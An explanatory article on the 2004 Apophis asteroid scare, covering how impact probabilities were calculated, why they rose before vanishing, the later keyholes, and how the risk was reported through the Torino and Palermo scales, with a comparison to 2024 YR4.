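# The 2004 Apophis asteroid scare and the reporting of provisional catastrophe probabilities

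## What happened in December 2004 and afterwards

Apophis is a near-Earth asteroid with a mean diameter of about 340 metres and a long axis of at least 450 metres, according to NASA. It circles the Sun in about 324 days, mostly inside Earth's orbit. For a few days in December 2004, astronomers calculated a rising chance that the asteroid, then provisionally designated 2004 MN4, would hit Earth on 13 April 2029. The published figure peaked at 2.7%, or 1 in 37, on 27 December. Later that day astronomers added measurements from images taken nine months earlier, and the chance of a 2029 impact fell to practically nothing. The following July, the discoverers chose the name Apophis, the Greek form of the Egyptian serpent god Apep.

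Astronomers work out an asteroid's orbit from images that show its position against the stars at given moments. They look for orbits that match those positions, a step called the orbit fit. Every measured position carries a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit about equally well. The positions these orbits predict for a given date spread over a region of space where the asteroid may be, called the uncertainty region. This region usually shrinks most when astronomers lengthen the observation arc, which is the time between the first and last observations used in the fit. They can do this by waiting and observing again, or by precovery, which means finding the asteroid in images taken before its discovery.

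An asteroid's observations are consistent with a range of possible orbits. The impact probability for a date is the share of those orbits, weighted by how well they fit the observations, in which the asteroid hits Earth on that date. Two automatic systems calculated it in 2004, Sentry at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California and NEODyS at the universities of Pisa and Valladolid. Each team had its own software and could check its results against the other's.

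### From two nights in June to 1 in 37

Roy Tucker, David Tholen and Fabrizio Bernardi found the asteroid on 19 June 2004 from Kitt Peak in Arizona and observed it again the next night. They then lost it because of bad weather, as Giorgini, Benner and colleagues recount in *Predicting the Earth encounters of (99942) Apophis* (2008). Their measurements were poor, with errors of nearly 2 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Tholen attributed the errors to wrong clock times and a faulty conversion from image to sky position, as Steven Chesley, who led Sentry, reports in *Potential impact detection for Near-Earth asteroids* (2006).

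On 18 December Gordon Garradd rediscovered the object by chance from Siding Spring in Australia. Two days later the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for asteroid observations, linked it to the June discovery. Sentry's first run, on 20 December, used only 1.7 days of December observations and gave a 1 in 5,000 chance of impact on 13 April 2029. Adding the June observations extended the observation arc to six months. An impact was still possible, but the June positions fitted badly, and the two teams held back their results while Tholen remeasured the images.

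They posted the first odds on 23 December. Every probability they published from then until the 27th was provisional, meaning that decisive evidence was still expected and likely to change the figure a lot. NASA's public figures come from *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4 Reaches Highest Score To Date On Hazard Scale* (Yeomans, Chesley and Chodas, 2004) and their update a day later, *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4* (2004). Chesley's later paper gives the number of observations behind some of these figures. Pisa's first figure comes from a newsletter on asteroid hazards, *NEO News (01/27/05) MN4 & Deep Impact* (Morrison, 2005), and the Christmas Day figure comes from a Space.com report, *Asteroid With Chance of Hitting Earth in 2029 Now Being Watched* (Britt, 2004).

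| Date (December 2004) | Observations | Chance of impact in 2029 | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | December only, 1.7-day arc | 1 in 5,000 | Sentry, in Chesley |
| 23 | 55, over 187 days | 0.4% (1 in 250) | Sentry, in Chesley |
| 23 | not given | around 1 in 300 | NASA notice, Yeomans and colleagues |
| 23 | not given | 1 in 170 | Pisa, in Morrison |
| 24 | 65 | 1.6% (about 1 in 60) | Sentry, in Chesley and Yeomans and colleagues |
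| 25 | 101 | 1 in 45 (2.2%) | Britt |
| 26 | 169 | 1 in 45 (2.2%) | Sentry |
| 27 | 176, over 190 days | 1 in 37 (2.7%) | Sentry |
| 27 | not given | 1 in 38 | NEODyS |

The three figures for 23 December are closer than they look. A later reconstruction of Sentry's result gives 1 in 233, close to Chesley's 0.4%, and the "around 1 in 300" in the NASA notice was probably a loose rounding. Pisa's 1 in 170 came from the other system, and because new observations were arriving by the hour, the two teams may have been fitting slightly different data. Even so, 1 in 170 and 1 in 233 differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

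Accounts of the following days also differ in small ways that don't change the course of events. At least one chronology dates the 1.6% figure to the 23rd, though the NASA update is dated the 24th. Bill Cooke, a NASA astronomer writing at the peak in Astronomy's *2004 MN4* (2004), based the 1 in 37 odds on 169 observations, while the later count is 176. Binzel (2004), in *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4*, a statement for the International Astronomical Union's working group on near-Earth objects, rounded the peak to about 1 in 40. The odds of impact rose about sixfold in four days. From the 24th, they made the asteroid the only object to have reached level 4 on the Torino scale, a public scale from 0 to 10 that combines the probability of an impact with its destructive energy.

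Between 23 and 27 December, astronomers around the world increased the number of observations from 55 to 176, while the observation arc grew only from 187 to 190 days. They were measuring the asteroid's current position more precisely, but the observations still covered nearly the same stretch of its orbit.

### The Spacewatch images

Several groups had meanwhile been searching old images for the asteroid. On 27 December Jeff Larsen and Anne Descour, of the Spacewatch Observatory near Tucson, found it, very faint, on images from 15 March 2004, three months before its discovery. They were lucky to find it, since its predicted position and brightness meant it should have been too faint to appear on those images.

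The March positions lengthened the arc by 96 days, to about 287. JPL refitted the orbit the same day. Yeomans, Chesley and Chodas announced in *Possibility of an Earth Impact in 2029 Ruled Out* (2004) that none of the asteroid's possible trajectories now hit the Earth or the Moon in 2029. Pisa's run on the new data finished in the early hours of 28 December, local time, and also ruled out the impact.

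Astronomers had said all along that further observations would probably reduce the odds of an impact to zero. This happened sooner than they expected, since according to *Whew! Asteroid Won't Hit Earth in 2029, Scientists Now Say*, they thought it would take days or weeks to get good enough data. The refitted orbit showed the asteroid passing about 10 Earth radii from Earth's centre. *Radar Observations Refine the Future Motion of Asteroid 2004 MN4* (Chodas, Chesley and colleagues, 2005) reduced that estimate to 5.7 Earth radii after radar measurements in January.

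### What an impact would have done

An impact would have caused a regional disaster but not a mass extinction. In December 2004 astronomers inferred a diameter of about 400 metres from the asteroid's brightness. This estimate was rough because a large, dark asteroid can look as bright as a smaller, more reflective one, and nobody yet knew how reflective this one was. Using that diameter, Cooke wrote in Astronomy that an impact would release energy equivalent to 1,400 megatons of TNT, nearly 28 times that of the largest nuclear weapon ever detonated. The crater would have been big enough to contain a small city, and the blast would have caused damage well beyond it. Sentry's later figure, for a somewhat smaller body, was about 1,200 megatons. The object that exploded over Siberia in 1908 released roughly 10 to 15 megatons.

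The death toll would have depended mostly on where Apophis fell. Millions of people could die if an asteroid of this size struck a major metropolitan area, according to The Planetary Society's *Will Apophis hit Earth*. An impact at sea would also have done harm. The Planetary Society's *OSIRIS-APEX, NASA's asteroid Apophis chaser* describes a simulated impact off the coast of Portugal in which a 4-metre wave hit almost a quarter of the country's population.

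Astronomers generally expect global consequences from asteroids a kilometre or more across. The one that wiped out the dinosaurs was at least 10 kilometres wide, with roughly 25,000 times the volume of Apophis. The 2.7% figure of 27 December was therefore the probability of a regional catastrophe on a known date more than 24 years away, though the location was unknown. That left time to try to deflect the asteroid or, at worst, to evacuate people.

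### The keyholes: 2036 and 2068

After astronomers ruled out an impact in 2029, an impact in a later year was still possible. Earth's gravity bends the path of any asteroid that passes close by, and a small difference in where the asteroid passes becomes a large difference in where it goes next. A keyhole is a small region near Earth that an asteroid must pass through during a flyby to hit Earth on a later return.

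If the 2029 flyby changed the orbital period of Apophis to 426 days, for example, six orbits would take seven years. Apophis and Earth would then both return to the same point in April 2036. Chesley calculated that the keyhole for a 2036 impact was 0.61 kilometres wide. Five others, for impacts between 2034 and 2048, were similar in size.

Because the keyhole was so small, a spacecraft could have prevented a 2036 impact by nudging the asteroid's 2029 path just far enough to miss it, a far smaller shift than one that has to clear the whole Earth. But astronomers would have needed to know the 2029 position to about a kilometre before they could say that the nudge was necessary. The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart worried that this knowledge would come too late, and argued in 2005 for sending a mission more or less immediately to put a radio transponder on the asteroid. Chesley estimated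 that there was only about a 5% chance that a 2036 impact would still look possible after the observations due in 2013, and thought that if it did, the sixteen years left before the flyby would be enough to mount a deflection.

The odds of an impact in 2036 rose before they fell, though by much less than in December 2004. Giorgini and colleagues put them at about 1 in 10,000 in July 2005, 1 in 6,200 before a radar measurement in May 2006 and 1 in 24,000 after it. Further telescope observations that summer lowered them to 1 in 45,000. Giorgini and colleagues also warned that such figures could be misleading, because the standard model of the asteroid's motion left out some small forces. One is the Yarkovsky effect, in which a rotating asteroid absorbs sunlight and gives it off again as heat in a slightly different direction, which gently pushes the asteroid along or against its motion. Chesley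 had calculated that this push could move Apophis by up to 500 kilometres by 2029, hundreds of times the width of a keyhole. Calculations that ignored these forces could therefore, in principle, rule out an impact that was still possible.

The 2013 observations largely ruled out an impact in 2036. That January, using new telescope data from New Mexico and Hawaii and radar from Goldstone in California, Yeomans put the odds below one in a million in JPL's *NASA Rules Out Earth Impact in 2036 for Asteroid Apophis*. By then another possible impact date had appeared. In *Yarkovsky-driven impact risk analysis for asteroid (99942) Apophis*, Farnocchia, Chesley and colleagues (2013) included the Yarkovsky effect by simulating many possible versions of the asteroid, since nobody knew which way its spin axis pointed. They found a chance of about 2.3 in a million, or 1 in 440,000, of an impact in 2068.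 By 2015 Sentry's figure for 2068 had risen to about 1 in 150,000, and Apophis then spent several years too close to the Sun in the sky for telescopes to follow it.

Observers saw Apophis again in 2020 and measured its Yarkovsky drift directly for the first time, finding that the orbit was shrinking by about 170 metres a year. In March 2021, Goldstone's radar measured the asteroid's distance to within about 150 metres when it was 17 million kilometres away. Davide Farnocchia explained in ESA's *Earth's gravity will alter Apophis' orbit during 2029 flyby* (2021) that the uncertainty in the 2029 position had fallen from hundreds of kilometres to a handful. That was enough to show that Apophis would miss the 2068 keyhole. NASA took the asteroid off its risk list, and JPL's *NASA Analysis* (2021) reported no risk of impact for at least the next hundred years.

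The predicted flyby has barely changed since. JPL's orbit solution of June 2024 leaves an uncertainty of about 3 kilometres in the 2029 distance. *Inversion Framework of Internal Mass Distribution Parameters of Asteroid Apophis* (August 2026) still starts from JPL's prediction that Apophis will pass closest to Earth at 21:46 Universal Time on 13 April 2029, about 31,600 kilometres above the surface. Geostationary satellites orbit higher, at about 36,000 kilometres. The flyby will lengthen the asteroid's orbital period to about 423 days, three days short of the 426 that would have brought it back to hit Earth in 2036. After six orbits it will be about 18 days too early to hit Earth, and some 46 million kilometres away from it.

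## How the impact probability was calculated and why it rose before it vanished

### From observations to a probability

To calculate the odds of an impact, JPL and Pisa fitted an orbit to the observations, estimated the orbit's uncertainty, projected that uncertainty forward to 13 April 2029, and found the share of it that fell on Earth. *Impact hazard monitoring* (Farnocchia, 2016) describes the standard methods.

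Six numbers give an asteroid's position and velocity at one moment, and the laws of motion determine the rest of its path. For each trial orbit, a computer calculates where the asteroid should have appeared in each image and compares that with the measured position. It divides each difference by the measurement's expected error, squares the result and adds up the squares. The total is called chi-squared, and the least-squares orbit is the one that makes it smallest. Analysts therefore have to decide how much error to expect from each observatory and when a measurement is bad enough to discard. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) recomputes the odds for 2024 YR4, an asteroid whose chance of impact briefly reached a few per cent in early 2025. It drops any observation that misses the fit by more than three times its expected error.

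An orbit's weight in the impact probability is proportional to exp(−χ²/2), so an orbit whose χ² is 2 above the minimum has about 37% of the best-fitting orbit's weight, and one whose χ² is 10 above has less than 1%. With at least several days of observations, the orbits that fit well usually fill an ellipsoid around the best fit. That ellipsoid corresponds to the uncertainty region in ordinary space.

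The computer then moves these orbits forward under the gravity of the Sun, the planets, the Moon and the three largest asteroids. The uncertainty region stretches along the orbit over time, mainly because small errors in the orbital period add up. Apophis had about 27 orbits to complete before April 2029, so if the fitted period was wrong by one second, the asteroid would arrive about 27 seconds early or late, which is roughly 800 kilometres at its orbital speed. The March 2004 images helped much more than another week of December observations would have, because they greatly reduced the uncertainty in the period.

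To see whether a possible orbit hits Earth, astronomers use the b-plane, a flat surface through Earth's centre at right angles to the asteroid's incoming path. They mark where each orbit would cross it if Earth's gravity did not bend the path. Gravity makes some orbits hit that would otherwise narrowly miss, so the target on the b-plane is wider than Earth. Its radius is R√(1 + 2GM/(Rv²)), where R is Earth's radius, M its mass, G the gravitational constant and v the asteroid's approach speed. At the 5.86 kilometres per second that Chesley gives for Apophis, the target is about 27,500 kilometres across, 2.2 times as wide as Earth.

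The last step is to find how much of the weight falls inside that circle. The direct way is the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws orbits at random according to their weights, runs each one forward and counts the hits. Tholen and Farnocchia, in *Detection of Yarkovsky Acceleration of (99942) Apophis*, ran 10 million copies of the asteroid through the following century and found 13 impacts. The method is reliable but slow. Finding a one-in-a-million risk requires about 4 million orbits, which Farnocchia estimates would take a single processor core a few days.

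Because the uncertainty region is long and thin, Sentry and NEODyS sample only a few thousand orbits along its length, called the line of variations, and interpolate between them. In December 2004 the region was only about 100 kilometres wide on the b-plane, so whether the asteroid would hit Earth depended almost entirely on its position along the region's length. According to Farnocchia, Earth covered the stretch from about 1.0 to 1.1 standard deviations from the best estimate. A normal distribution gives a 2.3% probability between those rounded limits, and the published 2.7% corresponds to a stretch just under 0.12 standard deviations wide.

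These figures also give a rough idea of how uncertain the prediction was. If a target 27,500 kilometres across covered a little over a tenth of a standard deviation, one standard deviation was roughly a quarter of a million kilometres, or about two thirds of the distance to the Moon.

### Why the odds rose

A simplified example, with numbers that are not those of Apophis, shows how better data can raise the odds of an impact that isn't going to happen. Suppose Earth is 2 units wide, the asteroid's position varies along a single line, and the best estimate of that position stays 6 units from Earth's centre. The error in the estimate is normally distributed, and new observations keep shrinking its standard deviation. The impact probability is the area under the normal curve between 5 and 7 units from the best estimate.

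| Standard deviation (units) | Distance from best estimate to Earth's centre, in standard deviations | Impact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 1 | 8.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 6 | about 3 in 10 million |

At first, the curve of the asteroid's possible positions is so wide and flat that Earth covers only a sliver of it. As the curve narrows, it excludes the most distant positions and rises over those that remain, including Earth's, so the odds of an impact increase even though the best estimate has not moved closer to Earth. Once the curve is narrower than the distance between the best estimate and Earth, Earth lies in the tail, where the odds fall very quickly.

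For a small target, the impact probability peaks when the standard deviation equals the distance from the best estimate to Earth. The peak is about 0.24 times the target's width divided by that distance, which gives 8.1% here. On 27 December 2004, Earth was 1.0 to 1.1 standard deviations from the best estimate, so Apophis was already close to that point. If the best estimate had stayed where it was, more data would soon have lowered the probability.

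By the same rough arithmetic, the best estimate had put the asteroid about a quarter of a million kilometres from Earth. The March images reduced that distance to about 64,000 kilometres, but they also cut the standard deviation to between 5,000 and 6,000 kilometres, less than a fortieth of what it had been. The odds of an impact therefore fell to practically nothing, even though the predicted flyby became much closer that day.

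### Why a rise gives no reason to expect another

The odds had risen for four days, but if the forecaster was calibrated, that was no reason to expect them to keep rising. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time, and so on for every other percentage. Today's probability must then equal the average of the values it might take tomorrow, weighted by how likely each value is. If that average were higher, the forecaster would already have grounds for the higher figure and should give it today.

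If the next observation settled whether Apophis would hit Earth, the 2.7% probability, or 1 in 37, would fall to 0 about 36 times in 37 and rise to 100% the other time. The average would still be 1 in 37. An astronomer could therefore publish 2.7% and say, without contradiction, that the figure would very probably drop to zero.

The rule also holds when new data reduce the uncertainty without eliminating it. In the example above, suppose the standard deviation is 10, the probability is 6.7%, and the next observations will cut the standard deviation to 2. The table kept the best estimate at 6 units, but in advance the new estimate could fall on either side of 6, with a standard deviation of √(10² − 2²), or about 9.8 units. In about a quarter of cases, it lands close enough to Earth for the probability to rise, to as much as 38%. In nearly two thirds of cases, the probability falls below 1%.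 Averaged over all cases, the probability is still 6.7%.

Chesley used this procedure to forecast how the 2036 risk would develop. He drew possible future best estimates from the current uncertainty, applied the smaller future uncertainty to each one, and calculated the resulting impact probabilities. As of 2005, there was only a 0.2% chance that a 2036 impact would still look possible after the 2021 radar observations. If it did, its estimated probability could be as high as roughly 20%.

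It would also be a mistake to discount a rise just because the odds usually go up before they vanish. An asteroid that is going to hit Earth shows the same early rise, and the published probability already allows for both outcomes.

Calibration also limits how often large rises should happen. If a calibrated probability starts at p, the chance that it ever reaches a higher value q is at most p/q. From Sentry's 0.4% on 23 December, the chance of ever reaching 2.7% was at most about 1 in 7. From the 1 in 5,000 of Sentry's first run, it was less than 1 in 100, although that run used under two days of observations. Such a climb is unusual for any given asteroid, but the monitoring systems check every newly discovered near-Earth asteroid, so one will occasionally occur.

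The later fall to zero doesn't show whether the 2.7% figure was right. A miss was 97.3% likely if it was, and would have been 99.9% likely if the correct probability had been 0.1%, so the outcome barely favours one figure over the other. A test would need many asteroids with odds of a few per cent. If the odds were around 2.7%, about one in 37 should hit. Such cases are rare among asteroids large enough to do serious damage. According to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), no asteroid other than Apophis rose above level 2 on the Torino scale until January 2025.

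Two other checks are available, though neither is decisive. NEODyS and Sentry gave nearly the same odds on 27 December, which suggests that neither team had made a software error, but both used the same telescope observations and would have shared any errors in them. The second check is 2014 AA, a small asteroid discovered about 20 hours before it hit Earth. When Farnocchia later ran the seven observations made before the impact through a method designed for very short observation arcs, the impact probability came out above 99%. So the calculations can come close to certainty when an asteroid is on course to hit Earth, at least in the final hours.

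### Errors in the data and the model

These calculations assume that the measurement errors are about as large as the analysts estimate. In January 2005, radar showed that they were larger, when the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico measured the asteroid's speed and distance directly. Giorgini and colleagues report that the first echoes, on 27 January, were 4.8 standard deviations from the predicted frequency. Two days later, the asteroid was 746 kilometres closer than predicted by the orbit fitted to telescope images.

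Refitting the orbit with the radar data exposed a systematic error of 1.4 arcseconds in the Spacewatch positions from March 2004, which had ruled out the 2029 impact a month earlier. Two other sources then remeasured the images, and their positions agreed with each other and with the radar. The correction moved the 2029 flyby 28,000 kilometres closer to Earth, to a distance that the earlier fit had excluded with 99.99995% confidence.

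That confidence amounts to odds of about 1 in 2 million, but it was valid only if the March positions had no shared error. Biases of an arcsecond or more occur far more often than once in 2 million, as the asteroid's June 2004 positions had already shown. When a fit gives a very small probability, the chance that something is wrong with the inputs can easily exceed that probability.

The impact remained ruled out after the correction, but the margin was smaller than it had looked. If the shift grows in proportion to the bias, a bias a little more than twice as large, in the same direction, could have produced a published probability of zero for an asteroid that was going to hit, and the error could have gone unnoticed until the radar observations a month later. I think this is a more serious concern about the December figures than the change from 2.7% to zero, because the calculation gave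 the wrong location for the asteroid's pass with high confidence.

The calculated impact probability also depends on how the observations are weighted. When NEODyS adopted a new weighting scheme in October 2019, it recomputed every orbit and warned that the change might affect its hazard results.

The other source of error is the physics. In December 2004 this hardly affected the probability of a 2029 impact, because the uncertainty from the measurements was hundreds of times larger than any shift the Yarkovsky effect could cause. But the effect matters a great deal for the later keyholes, some of which are only metres wide. Its size depends on the asteroid's diameter, density, reflectivity, surface heating and the tilt of its spin axis. In 2013 astronomers had only rough values for most of these, so Farnocchia and colleagues had to assume a distribution for each to get a single probability.

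In *Impact Probability Under Aleatory And Epistemic Uncertainties*, Tardioli, Farnocchia and colleagues (2020) asked how high the impact probability could be if those assumptions were wrong. Using what astronomers knew in 2013, they replaced each assumed distribution with a family of possible ones. The diameter, for instance, could follow any normal distribution with a mean between 270 and 385 metres and a standard deviation between 5 and 60 metres. They then searched for the combination of distributions that gave the highest impact probability.

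| Impact year | Keyhole width | Probability with the reference distributions | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 616 m | 5 in a billion | 46 in a million |
| 2068 | 2.25 m | 2.2 in a million | 16 in a million |

The bound is about 7 times the reference value for 2068 and about 9,000 times for 2036. The ratio is much larger for 2036 because that keyhole was far out in the tail of the predicted positions, where the probability depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. The 2068 keyhole was near the middle, where changing the assumptions makes only a moderate difference.

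Tardioli and colleagues describe these bounds as very conservative because they chose wide ranges to demonstrate the method. Much of the increase for 2036 came from letting the spin axis point in any direction. The upper bound drops from 46 to 2.7 in a million when the spin distribution is held at its reference values. The lower bound is zero in both cases because some of the allowed spin directions would push the asteroid away from the keyholes.

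Better observations eventually replaced most of these assumptions. ESA's *Impact monitoring for Apophis computed including the Yarkovsky effect* used data up to 17 January 2021 and a measured value for the Yarkovsky effect, and put the odds of an impact in 2068 at about 1 in 900,000. Radar observations ruled out that impact shortly afterwards, in March.

### Rediscovering Apophis in 2021

Astronomers repeated the calculation for the 2029 flyby between December 2020 and March 2021, when the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) used Apophis to rehearse the response to a dangerous asteroid. *Infamous asteroid Apophis 'rediscovered' as scientists test asteroid defense mechanisms* explains that participants could not use any earlier data, so they had to find the asteroid again and fit its orbit from new observations alone. *Apophis planetary defense campaign* (Reddy, Kelley and colleagues,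 2022) reports that new positions were available for the risk calculation almost immediately, which let the team update the odds in real time.

The odds of a 2029 impact rose from 0.6% on 23 December 2020 to 6% on 22 January 2021, and reached 16% before falling to zero. Everyone involved knew from the withheld data that Apophis would miss.

The simple example predicts a peak of about that size. Tholen and Farnocchia put the asteroid's actual distance from Earth's centre on the b-plane at 47,355 kilometres. If the target is 27,500 kilometres wide and the best estimate stays at the true position, the highest probability is about 14%. In 2004, however, the best estimate was several times farther from Earth than the true position when the odds peaked, and the Spacewatch images then ruled out the impact in one step.

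The peak impact probability for the same flyby was therefore 2.7% with one set of observations and 16% with another, and neither figure required a mistake. An impact probability depends on the data used to calculate it, so two groups of astronomers with different data can both calculate correctly and get different results.

As the real odds fell, the organisers switched to an invented copy of Apophis on a collision course so the rehearsal could continue. By 15 March, with radar data included, the calculated impact probability was 0% for the real asteroid and 100% for the copy.

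## How the risk was reported to the public

### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers published the odds that Apophis would hit Earth along with a level on the Torino scale, which is meant to tell the public how seriously to take a possible impact. The level depends on the impact's probability and energy. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised the scale, and the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999.

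At level 1, an impact is about as likely as a random impact by an asteroid of the same size in any one year. Level 2 covers likelier impacts with a probability below 1%. Levels 3 and 4 cover probabilities of 1% or more, with level 3 for local destruction and level 4 for regional devastation. Levels 5 to 7 are for more serious threats, and levels 8 to 10 are for certain collisions.

An asteroid's Torino Scale level does not depend on how soon the impact could happen, as NASA notes in its guide to the scale. A 2% chance of regional devastation is level 4 whether the possible impact is next year or decades away. Binzel's paper introducing the scale, *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), therefore recommends always giving the date with the level.

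Among themselves, astronomers more often use the Palermo scale, which also accounts for the time until the possible impact. It compares that impact with the background risk, meaning the chance that some asteroid of at least the same size will hit Earth before the same date. The value is log₁₀(p / fT), where p is the impact probability, T is the number of years until the date and f is the number of such impacts expected per year. A value of 0 means the possible impact is as likely as the background risk, and each point above or below 0 is a factor of ten.

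The standard formula for f, the yearly background rate of impacts with an energy of at least E megatons, is 0.03 × E^(−0.8). For the 1,400 megatons astronomers expected from Apophis, this gives one impact about every 11,000 years, or a 0.22% chance over the 24.3 years to April 2029. The peak probability of 2.7% was about 12 times as high, and the base-10 logarithm of that ratio gives a Palermo value of 1.1. In his statement for the IAU, Binzel rounded this to about 1.0, or ten times the background.

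This value depends heavily on the assumed background rate. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (D'Abramo, 2010) uses a different approximation, 20 × D^(−2.4) impacts a year for asteroids at least D metres across. At that rate, an asteroid at least 400 metres across hits Earth every 88,000 years on average, and Apophis would have scored about 2.

### The notices of 23 and 24 December

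In their first notice, Yeomans and colleagues put the odds of an impact on 13 April 2029 at around 1 in 300 and wrote that this "should not be of public concern". They expected the figure to change from day to day and thought further tracking would, in all likelihood, rule out an impact. They reported a Torino level of 2 and quoted its official description.

They also gave context that neither scale provides. Their best estimate, which they called very uncertain, was that the asteroid would pass about 780,000 kilometres away, twice as far as the Moon. An asteroid of this size comes that close about once every five years. A diagram showed the cloud of possible positions, with only a tiny part touching Earth.

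The update on 24 December was three sentences long. It gave the probability of impact as 1.6%, or odds of about 60 to 1 against, and rated the asteroid 4 on the Torino scale. It also gave a "better than 98% chance" that further observations over the following months would rule out an impact.

The 1.6%, 60 to 1 and 98% figures all express the same estimate. Giving all three helps readers who would otherwise focus only on the 1.6%, but the 98% was not additional evidence that Earth was safe. It was also slightly too high as a forecast that astronomers would rule out an impact within months, because the calculation gave only the chance that the asteroid would miss, which was 98.4%. An asteroid that is going to miss can remain a possible impactor for years, as Apophis later did for 2036.

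The update did not explain what level 4 meant, why the odds had risen about fivefold in a day, or that odds often rise before they fall to zero. Readers who had learned on the 23rd that the risk would probably go away could not tell from the update that a rise was consistent with that. Neither notice described what an impact would do.

The first notice reported that a second system, NEODyS, had also detected the possible impact and made similar predictions. The IAU offered a voluntary expert review of impact predictions and treated agreement between the two systems as sufficient. But Binzel's statement announcing that the review was satisfied is dated 30 December, three days after the Spacewatch images had ruled out the impact. During the scare, the public relied on the two teams having checked each other's results.

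### Coverage over Christmas

Space.com ran the story on the morning of 24 December and updated it that night and again on Christmas Day. *Asteroid With Chance of Hitting Earth in 2029 Now Being Watched* repeated NASA's odds and NASA's expectation that the risk would disappear, and explained that an impact would cause regional rather than global damage. It accompanied the Christmas Day figure of 1 in 45 with the asteroid's 97.8% chance of missing.

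Space.com's report was less reassuring about the Torino level. It described level 4 as "reserved for 'events meriting concern'", the scale's original and more alarming wording. NASA's notice the day before had quoted a newer version, in which level 2 is no cause for public concern.

On 26 December an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 220,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The disaster took over the news just as the asteroid's impact odds approached their peak, and it very likely displaced the story, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. It can't fully explain the limited coverage, because the asteroid had reached level 4 two days earlier. A later presentation to IAWN, the asteroid warning network, points to the holiday instead, describing a real concern that lasted a few days "while the media were all off for Christmas".

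### False alarms and the case for publishing at once

Astronomers had been arguing about such announcements for years. In *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler 2005), Yeomans said that such announcements damaged the credibility of NASA's asteroid programme because the public saw NASA predict an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day. Binzel said that warnings of very unlikely impacts had frightened people, the opposite of what he intended when he created the impact risk scale.

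Brian Marsden, of the Minor Planet Center, wanted a measure that would stop the numbers from jumping "all over the place from day to day". He proposed dividing the length of time over which astronomers had observed an object by the time until its first possible impact, and ignoring anything with a ratio below 0.01. He said this would have avoided the "silly business" with Apophis, but his rule would have allowed the announcement. On 23 December, the observations spanned 187 days and the possible impact was 24.3 years away, which gives a ratio of 0.021. The ratio would have stayed steady while the odds rose, but only because it does not measure how likely the asteroid is to hit.

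D'Abramo made a statistical version of the complaint. For asteroids of a given size, he divided the number that hit Earth each year by the number that the monitoring systems add to their risk lists each year. For an asteroid the size of Apophis, the result is less than one in a million, and D'Abramo argued that this is the right probability to use when judging a newly listed asteroid.

That would be reasonable if astronomers had known only that Apophis was on the list, but in December 2004 they knew much more. No other asteroid of its size had reached a 1% chance of impact, since that would have put it at level 4 too. An average over hundreds of asteroids with much smaller odds is therefore a poor guide to the risk from Apophis, whose odds were 2.7%. D'Abramo's figure is useful for telling the public how rarely a place on the risk list leads to an impact.

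One argument for publishing is that the information is hard to keep secret. Observatories share their measurements openly, and anyone with the right software can calculate an orbit from them. *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005) recounts how, in 2002, a reporter found JPL's calculations for the asteroid 2002 NT7 and spread the story that it was on course to hit Earth in 2019. Astronomers ruled out the impact within days. The odds JPL posted did not show that the asteroid was on a collision course, though critics could still blame JPL for posting them. Publishing an official explanation with the odds might have prevented the mistake.

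Publishing impact odds also brings in the observations that settle whether an asteroid will hit. In its December 2004 statement, the IAU working group praised amateurs and professionals for sharing their data and odds in real time. Private alerts could recruit professional observatories but would miss many amateurs, and an alert sent to observatories worldwide is unlikely to stay private for long.

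The IAU group decided in favour of openness after a few days of checking calculations and gathering more data. Binzel told Rayl that this was a consensus, "which doesn't mean everyone agrees", and that reporters would keep treating a withdrawn warning as a mistake. The astronomers' choice seems right to me given the evidence about observations and leaks. The damage to public trust is much harder to judge, because Yeomans and Binzel offered only their impressions of how people reacted, without measurements.

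### The new wording

The IAU's revision of the Torino scale made the news in April 2005. It replaced the scale's descriptions but kept the calculations and the numbers.

| Level | Original description | Revised description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Events meriting careful monitoring" | A routine discovery, with no cause for public attention or concern |
| 2 | "Meriting concern" | Merits attention by astronomers, with no cause for public attention or concern |
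| 3 and 4 | "Meriting concern" | Merits attention by astronomers, and by the public and officials if the encounter is less than a decade away |

Binzel told Rayl that astronomers had understood "careful monitoring" to mean that they should keep tracking the object, while the public thought it meant that scientists were worried and were trying to find out whether everyone was going to die. The new descriptions of levels 1 to 4 also state that further observations will probably bring the level down to 0.

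The scale was reworded before the Apophis scare, although news of the change came less than four months after it. MIT News (2005) reports that the new wording appeared in a book chapter in autumn 2004, after nearly a year of consultation with astronomers. NASA's notice of 23 December 2004 quotes it. The revision was a response to complaints about the scale since 1999, and Apophis was its first serious test.

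The revision also added time to the scale, but only in the descriptions of the levels. Under the new wording, a level 4 asteroid merited public attention if the possible impact was less than ten years away. One with the same odds that might hit in 24 years was a matter for astronomers.

### 2024 YR4

Twenty years later, another asteroid went above level 2. A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and the monitoring systems soon estimated about a 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By then the European Space Agency (ESA) had added a third system, Aegis. According to slides from IAWN (2025), the results became official on 27 January, when the estimates from all three systems were above 1%.

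IAWN notified the United Nations two days later, the first time IAWN had issued such a warning outside an exercise. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that the probability peaked on 18 February at 3.1% in Sentry's calculation, 2.8% in ESA's and 2.3% in NEODyS's. The probability fell below 1% by 20 February and was 0.004% on 24 February. *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* (Howells, 2025) gives 0.001% for 25 February.

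| | Apophis | 2024 YR4 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak probability | 2.7%, December 2004 | 3.1%, February 2025 |
| Estimated diameter at the time | about 400 m | 40 to 90 m |
| Time until the possible impact | 24 years | just under 8 years |
| Time spent above 1% | about 3 days | about 24 days |
| Torino level | 4 | 3 |
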